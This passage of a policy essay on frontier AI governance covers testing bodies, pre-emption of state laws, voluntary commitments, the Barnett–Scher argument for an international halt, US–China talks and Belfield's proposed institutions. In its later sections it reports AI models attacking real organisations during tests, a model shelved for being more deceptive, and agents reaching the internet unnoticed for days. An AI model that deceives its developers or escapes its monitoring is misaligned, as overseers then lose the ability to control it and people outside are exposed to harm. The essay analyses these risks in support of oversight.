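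In his proposals on recursive self-improvement, Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Since the company considers the longer period necessary for safety, its choice of less than a quarter of that time is a fairly good indication of how long it thinks it can wait if other developers do not.

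### Governments can leave too

A government that stops testing pays no fine either. It may save money and please companies that dislike delays, and officials can hope that nothing goes wrong before the next election. Little protects federal testing in the United States from such a decision. One president created the reporting duties for large training runs by executive order, the next president revoked that order, and CAISI still depends on the commerce secretary's support.

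Officials can also damage a testing body without closing it. In April 2026 CAISI hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as its director. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out on Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a report in The Washington Post. Officials objected that he had worked at Anthropic, which the administration had been quarrelling with for months.

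His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. It promised to announce a new director within weeks (Quartz, 2026), but had still not filled the post in November.

Conflict-of-interest rules could address legitimate concerns about a tester who recently worked for one of the companies being tested. Removing someone because the president's staff are feuding with that person's former employer is a different matter. Few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model, and choosing testers on political grounds leaves even fewer available. Companies may also begin to wonder whether officials will use bad test results against firms they dislike, which would weaken the companies' reason to cooperate.

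Voters sometimes punish governments for inaction. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. People also object to data centres because of their local use of land and electricity, so the poll does not show how many were voting about safety tests.

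### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, though it has no comparable law to replace theirs. Overriding state law with federal law is called pre-emption.

| Date | Federal move | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Removed by the Senate, 99 votes to 1 |
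| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365: a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and less broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones | In force, but cannot itself repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | A White House outline for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | A House draft to override state AI laws for three years | Followed by the FRONTIER Act |
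| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that state AI laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Pending, while one sponsor rewrites it |

*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the Senate vote and most of the later steps, and *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the House draft. None of these moves has become a statute, so California's frontier law remains in force, and New York's and Illinois' will take effect on schedule unless something changes.

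Pressure on states can still work without a federal statute. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed to the change, but a state that expects years in court has a reason to compromise.

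On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the Act would override a state deadline of 30 days. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. She has not released the full text, and it would sometimes be hard to tell which law is weaker, such as when a state requires stricter audits than the federal law but allows slower incident reports.

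Companies reasonably object to rules that differ between states. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, wants one standard for all 50 states and argues that inconsistent laws are hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, responded to the idea of blocking state laws for three years by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and issues such as fraud and children's safety to the states. On 22 November, the country's governors, from both parties, recommended a similar division, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

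The complaint is weaker for frontier developers than for other technology companies. Frontier developers are few and rich, and the three state laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements. A single federal law would still be better if it were at least as strong as the state laws. Overriding the state laws before writing federal rules would leave American developers with almost no binding duties in the meantime.

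The new Democratic majorities make a ban on state laws less likely, but they don't guarantee a strong federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

### Whether voluntary steps lead to law

Defenders of voluntary oversight often present it as a first stage, in which companies try out a practice and find that it works before legislators make it compulsory. Critics answer that a voluntary scheme gives politicians an excuse to do nothing. There are examples of both outcomes.

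The defenders' best case begins with Anthropic's 2023 policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and by early 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic's example, according to Williams and Freund. California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in September 2025, and New York followed in December. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice also drew on them. Illinois has since introduced a similar requirement for audits, which a few developers had already begun to allow. At the federal level, companies promised the White House that they would test their models, and just three months later Executive Order 14110 required developers to report test results, although that requirement did not last.

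The critics can point out that, in the more than three years since those promises, Congress has passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models. On 29 September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson, who had recently said that AI legislation could not be rushed, helped announce the new voluntary accord, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). On the same day Senator Cruz blocked Senator Warner's attempt to pass a safety bill. Anthropic itself has conceded that its thresholds did not produce the government action it had hoped for.

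Congress had been just as inactive before the accord, so the accord did not clearly cause its inaction. Two months after the accord, Amodei, whose company had signed it, called for compulsory testing and for regulators who could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk was unacceptable. He also opposes broad pre-emption of state laws, according to thezvi. The accord leaves open whether its steps should become law. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quotes its text: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

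Voluntary practice seems to help legislators who already want to act, by giving them wording to copy and proof that companies can comply, but it does little to persuade the others. It also influences which commitments legislators copy. The states required developers to write and publish a safety framework, which most large developers were already doing. They did not adopt Anthropic's promise to pause, and five months after California's law was signed, Anthropic had dropped it.

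Turning a voluntary practice into law can encourage companies to promise less. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so every ambitious commitment in it is a legal risk. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to help meet its legal duties and can presumably revise its voluntary policy without changing that framework. Legislators could avoid this problem by setting minimum commitments themselves, but they would then have to settle the technical questions they had left to the companies.

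Turning voluntary practice into law is also slow. California's law took effect more than two years after Anthropic's first policy, and it mainly required companies to publish documents. Amodei warned in September that the world had six to 12 months.

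## Whether limited oversight is enough without broader governance

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher criticized the "Light-Touch" world, which is roughly the present arrangement. They would still expect a catastrophe if every leading developer kept its promises and gave testers all the access they asked for. Enough has happened since May 2025 to check some of their expectations.

### The argument against a light-touch world

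Barnett and Scher rely on four premises:

1. Governments will not leave AI to private companies once it affects military power and the economy.
2. Dangerous abilities will spread, because foreign states will steal some models and companies will publish the weights of others.
3. Companies will race one another, which leaves them little time to notice and solve unexpected problems.
4. Alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, may take decades of research.

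Whether limited oversight is enough depends mostly on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, companies racing each other may still build systems that do what they are told, and the main remaining danger is what people tell them to do. If it is hard, even good testing is not enough. A developer can learn from a test that its model is badly aligned, but not how to build a better one, and its rivals meanwhile keep building models without having solved the problem either.

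Barnett and Scher know of no credible plan for continuing safely on the present course. Limited oversight might still work without one, because officials and companies can improvise as problems appear. But improvising would not help after a loss of control if, as Barnett and Scher believe, it is irreversible.

### What has happened since 2025

Their prediction about governments has held up well. In 2026 the US government arranged early access to models for its national security agencies, forced Anthropic to suspend two products and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release. In November President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Executives still decide what to train and, mostly, when to release it, so officials have disrupted light-touch oversight without replacing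 it. Their interventions also mainly concerned hacking and foreign access, and a government can become deeply involved in AI for military reasons while still doing little about loss of control.

The spread of models depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of China's lag are a rough guide. Dario Amodei puts that lag at six to 12 months. In September, Trump claimed a US lead of at least a year, and perhaps a year and a half, quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was explaining why the United States had no need to share anything, so he had a reason to choose a high figure.

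GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September 2026, and by Amodei's estimate open-weight models would match it between March and September 2027. OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking abilities with filters and monitoring, but a user could remove these from an open-weight equivalent. The lag may be shorter for particular skills, especially if developers distil them from American models. Two evaluations in the summer already suggested that Chinese models had caught up in cybersecurity.

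Neither testing nor compute reporting does much about attackers who use Chinese open-weight models. The White House framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, and Chinese developers do not report their training runs to Washington. The European Commission can restrict a foreign model in the EU, but it cannot delete copies already downloaded. American officials are considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). This would show which businesses depend on the models, but attackers would not disclose their use.

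Testing a model before release therefore mostly gives defenders more time. They get the 30 days in the June order, plus several months because open-weight models lag behind the frontier. If open-weight developers closed that gap, a careful American review would do very little to protect people.

Theft of model weights could remove the delay altogether. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, describes RAND's five levels of security for weights in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. Keeping out a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. The risk also grows with the number of developers. In a hypothetical case where each of eight companies has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that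 at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. Good security at most companies may therefore not be enough.

The evidence on racing is mixed. Several executives called for a slower pace in September, and Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. But each company still watches its rivals, and governments are competing too. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington that month, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

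Current alignment methods plainly do not keep capable models within their instructions reliably. Models from several companies attacked real organisations during tests in 2026, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. It is much less clear that better methods will take decades, and Barnett and Scher refer readers to other authors for most of that case. They need that claim to justify a very long halt, but the weaker claim that alignment is unsolved and could turn out to be hard is enough to justify preparing for one.

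### Three ways out, and the alternative Barnett and Scher prefer

Barnett and Scher consider three ways in which a light-touch world might reach safety.

In one scenario, American companies build AI so powerful that the United States gains a decisive advantage over every other country and makes them accept its rules. Amodei described a similar scenario in a 2024 essay. Pursuing this outcome risks war with countries that anticipate it, and it requires the United States' own AI systems to stay under control.

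Another relies on defence. Democratic countries use AI to build protections so good that hostile groups can have powerful models without doing great harm.

The last is an international agreement under which the United States and China monitor each other's AI projects to confirm that neither is seeking a decisive advantage, and both increase their systems' abilities slowly. If one side caught the other cheating, the agreement could give way to threats.

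All three require alignment to be fairly easy, since companies continue to build more capable systems in each. Barnett and Scher add that governments cannot currently agree to ban misaligned AI while permitting other progress, because no existing method can reliably tell whether a system is misaligned. An inspector could therefore confirm the size of a training run, but not that the resulting model was safe.

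Barnett and Scher propose building an "Off Switch", by which they mean the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. It would have to handle emergencies, such as an AI system acting on its own, and sustain a long moratorium. Governments could build it without committing to use it, just as a factory can install an emergency stop without expecting an accident. They want governments to eventually use it for a "Halt", an international ban on frontier AI development and deployment that might last decades.

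They compare this with three other courses. In one, a US national project, the government itself races to build advanced AI. In another, the threat of sabotage, countries keep their AI weak because rivals would otherwise attack their data centres or corrupt their training runs.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
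| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher's ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They rate the risk of war as lower under light-touch oversight than under a national project, because China has less reason to panic about private companies than about a military programme. Someone who fears war more than loss of control could accept the whole table and still prefer the present arrangement to a national project.

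The halt has its own weaknesses, some of which Barnett and Scher list. It would be hard to set up, it would delay the benefits of AI, and an authoritarian government might abuse the machinery. It would also become harder to enforce as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 10^23 after ten years. The larger run in the earlier example, which occupied 100,000 chips for 29 days, could then be done in the same time with about 100 chips, which would fit easily in an ordinary building. Governments could restrict research on algorithms too, but that would be even harder to police than chips.

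### What the United States and China have agreed

China would have to take part in any lasting halt, or in any agreement that let both countries continue under supervision. The two governments talked about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026 but put very little in writing.

Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Trump said he did not want to change anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) quotes his post, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who favours modest voluntary safeguards, had proposed that the United States and China notify each other of problems.

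The visit produced two written promises. The Chinese list of outcomes, reprinted in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House using almost the same words, except that it called the technology "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions inspections, limits on training or the exchange of compute figures. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had expected a hotline and warned that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how seriously each government took it.

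On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods would help each government interpret the other's results. It is unclear whether the planned exchange took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

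Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. No written statement issued after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

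Between the two meetings, Trump went from refusing to negotiate limits to announcing joint limits, which is more than most observers expected in September. But he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day he met Xi.

Talks on even a simpler agreement can move slowly. In September the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In November they were still working on it, and officials in Washington were divided over it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). That memorandum is meant to prevent accidents between forces that already watch each other closely. Verifying what happens inside a data centre would be much harder and require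 far more trust.

### The case for staying with limited oversight

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known argument for relying on defence. Supporters of this approach, which they call defensive acceleration, argue that capable AI will spread anyway, so society should put its effort into technologies that protect people from attack.

Software is the best example. Defenders have the source code, can get new models before attackers do, and need to repair a flaw only once to protect everyone who installs the update. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them, widely used software could become much harder to attack. The June order's clearinghouse and its early access for trusted partners follow the same logic. On this view, testing before release has to give defenders advance warning of new capabilities, but it does not have to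 prove a model safe.

Barnett and Scher reply that defence would have to succeed against every dangerous technology, including biological weapons, which they think are much easier to use than to stop. Threats of retaliation don't deter an attacker who is willing to die. Even in software, a patch protects only those who install it, and a rural hospital may take months to do so.

They do accept that some measures, such as monitoring orders for synthetic DNA, could improve the odds. But screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part, and under a voluntary scheme customers can use a supplier that doesn't. Defence against biological attack will probably require binding rules, even if those rules apply to DNA companies rather than AI developers. Buterin's case is therefore stronger as an argument against halting AI than as an argument that testing and reporting are enough.

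Another argument, which Barnett and Scher credit to Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2024), is that several private developers would spread power more widely than one national project. Whoever controlled the only organisation with highly capable AI might be able to ignore courts, voters and other countries. When several developers compete, customers and officials can turn to a rival, and each company has an incentive to expose another's abuses.

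Belfield reaches a similar judgement about governments. He compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the national project last for peacefulness, avoiding hostility between states and resisting misuse by its own leaders, but ranks the private project last for legitimacy, security and safety.

The invented theft figures show the trade-off. The chance of losing at least one model in a given year was 57% with eight developers, but would be 10% with one equally careful developer, and a government project would probably guard its weights better. Barnett and Scher also doubt that competition would prevent a seizure of power, since an aggressive group could use tools such as extortion even if it had rivals. Davidson and Hadshar's concern counts against nationalisation, but it is not a reason to prefer voluntary oversight to licensing, because a regulator can license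 eight companies as well as one.

Many American officials worry more that heavier rules would delay useful products and research. If AI speeds up medicine, people who might have lived will die during the delay. Rules that bind only American companies could also let China take the lead. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

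How much a rule would shorten the lead depends on what it delays. If the lead is a year, as Trump says, a 30-day review before public release would take up about a twelfth of it. That loss need not grow with each new model, because the company can train the next one during the review. Delays before internal use can add up, because the company cannot use the new model to help build the next one while it waits. With two generations a year and a 90-day wait for each, the company could lose six months a year, and the lead might be gone after two years.

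The China argument is therefore a serious objection to a long halt by the United States alone, but a weak one to a short review. It does not apply in the same way to the halt Barnett and Scher propose, which China would join and others could verify. The difficulty with their proposal is reaching such an agreement without the United States first giving up its lead.

Limited oversight may make stronger governance easier to introduce later. Governments that test models train staff, learn which methods work and collect evidence about how serious the danger is. Barnett and Scher partly agree, and list reporting requirements and export controls among the light-touch measures that might make a later halt easier.

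Since 2025, Britain's testing team has kept publishing its work, but the United States has dropped compute reporting, and CAISI has lost two directors in a year. Testing prepares a country for stronger rules only if someone retains the staff and the records.

### Testing and reporting inside a larger system

Belfield's proposal for four institutions, modelled partly on the control of nuclear technology, shows where the two tools could fit. He wrote it while Executive Order 14110 was in force and assumed that American compute reporting would continue.

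The first is a domestic regulator with more power than any American agency now has over AI. A company would report a planned training run and submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do for their plants. Eventually, it might need permission to start the run. Auditors would receive anonymised reports from large data centres and could send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip in use for an unreported run would respond too late. After testing, the regulator could refuse to authorise release or require further training and safeguards.

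An international AI agency would check that countries enforced such rules. Belfield would model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. National testing institutes would begin by sharing methods and results, and methods they all adopted could become international standards. Remote monitoring and visits to data centres would come later.

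Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons object that governments agreed on how dangerous those weapons were but do not agree about AI, and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield replies that testing can provide evidence of how dangerous AI is, and that frontier training needs enormous, visible buildings, even though the finished model does not. His reply is sound for large training runs, but it does not help with a model that someone has already published.

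The agency would need a way to pressure countries that refused inspection. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. These chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Their supply chain is unusually concentrated, with only one to three companies involved in many of its steps, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear good. A useful register could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

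Each chip would have an identity number and a recorded owner. Officials could estimate the chip's location from how long it took to respond to a signal. Because chips become outdated quickly, a country that lost access to new ones would soon fall behind.

The fourth institution is a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would build a shared computing cluster for the largest training runs. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States has the most influence. Partners would see risk assessments and test results throughout training, and the companies would have less reason to race one another. He considers it the least feasible of the three kinds of AI project he compares. The F-35 programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

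| Institution | What tests and compute reports supply | What it adds | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulator | Notice of large runs; evidence about each model | Power to refuse a run or a release; audits of data centres | Legislators have to grant the powers |
| International agency | Shared methods; national reports to compare | Inspection by outsiders; common standards; shared benefits | Trade secrets and fear of spying |
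| Secure Chips Agreement | Reported clusters to compare with chip sales | A penalty for countries that refuse inspection | Smuggling, and chips made in China |
| Allied partnership | Assessments and tests throughout training | Joint control of the largest runs; less racing | Cost, and American reluctance to share control |

In a hypothetical case, a company in a member country plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It reports the run, and the regulator approves it after reading the safety argument. Auditors check that the company isn't using its other chips for unreported training. National testers examine the finished model, and the regulator decides whether to allow its release. International inspectors later review the regulator's work. If they find that it approves everything without scrutiny, other members can stop selling chips to that country. The compute report and the test are the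 same as today's, but each now leads to an enforceable decision.

Including China is the hardest part of broader governance. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. An agency without China could raise standards in the countries that build most frontier models, but it could not verify a global halt. The chip agreement might let China regain access to chips in return for inspections, but China would have less reason to accept if it would rather make its own. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, though he thought China's own chip industry was probably many years behind.

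The broader institutions may also take too long to build. The IAEA began work in 1957, and its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades, and he assumes that frontier training will continue to need huge amounts of compute. If Amodei's warning of six to 12 months is roughly right, the domestic regulator is the only one of the four institutions that could exist in time, because a legislature can create it without waiting for other countries.

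### Signs that would favour each side

The spring and summer of 2027 should be a fairly clear test of the defensive argument. If open-weight models match Astra's hacking ability by then and attacks on hospitals, banks and power companies do no more damage than before, Buterin's supporters will have good evidence that defence can keep pace in software. If attackers repeatedly use those models to shut down essential services, it will be hard to argue that a month's early access is enough.

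In biology, controlled studies with volunteers could provide evidence on the dispute without anyone having to wait for an attack. If they showed that an open-weight model greatly helped novices with the critical laboratory steps, Barnett and Scher's fear about the spread of models would look well founded. The theft of a leading developer's weights would also support their fear, whether or not the thief used the model.

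How developers respond to bad findings will also help show whether limited oversight is enough. The case for it would look stronger if an outside tester published a serious finding and the company held back a profitable model until someone had independently checked the fix. It would look much weaker if the company released the model anyway, or kept using it internally, and no official had the power to intervene.

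Whether limited oversight is enough also depends on how quickly companies notice when their own systems misbehave. In July, OpenAI's staff took at least 11 days to notice that its agents had reached the internet. If monitoring in 2027 stops such agents before they reach a real target, and outside evaluators confirm it, people may be able to manage imperfectly aligned models for some time. More break-ins that are discovered weeks later, or by the victims, would be evidence against this.

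A year without an AI disaster would be weaker evidence for limited oversight than it might seem. Barnett and Scher worry most about systems more capable than any that exist now, so they can expect calm until shortly before a disaster without contradicting themselves. This makes their view hard to refute, and their case would be stronger if they named a level of capability at which safe operation would change their minds. Further government intervention would not settle whether limited oversight is enough either, since officials may step in for commercial or military reasons that have little to do with safety.

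Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, their fourth meeting this year. If they agreed on a written text that defined the joint guardrails, named the people who answer the incident channel and let each side check something the other had reported, that would show that broader governance is more achievable than its critics assume, though not that it is necessary. If the meeting produces only another promise to talk, countries that want stronger oversight will have to start with their own laws.
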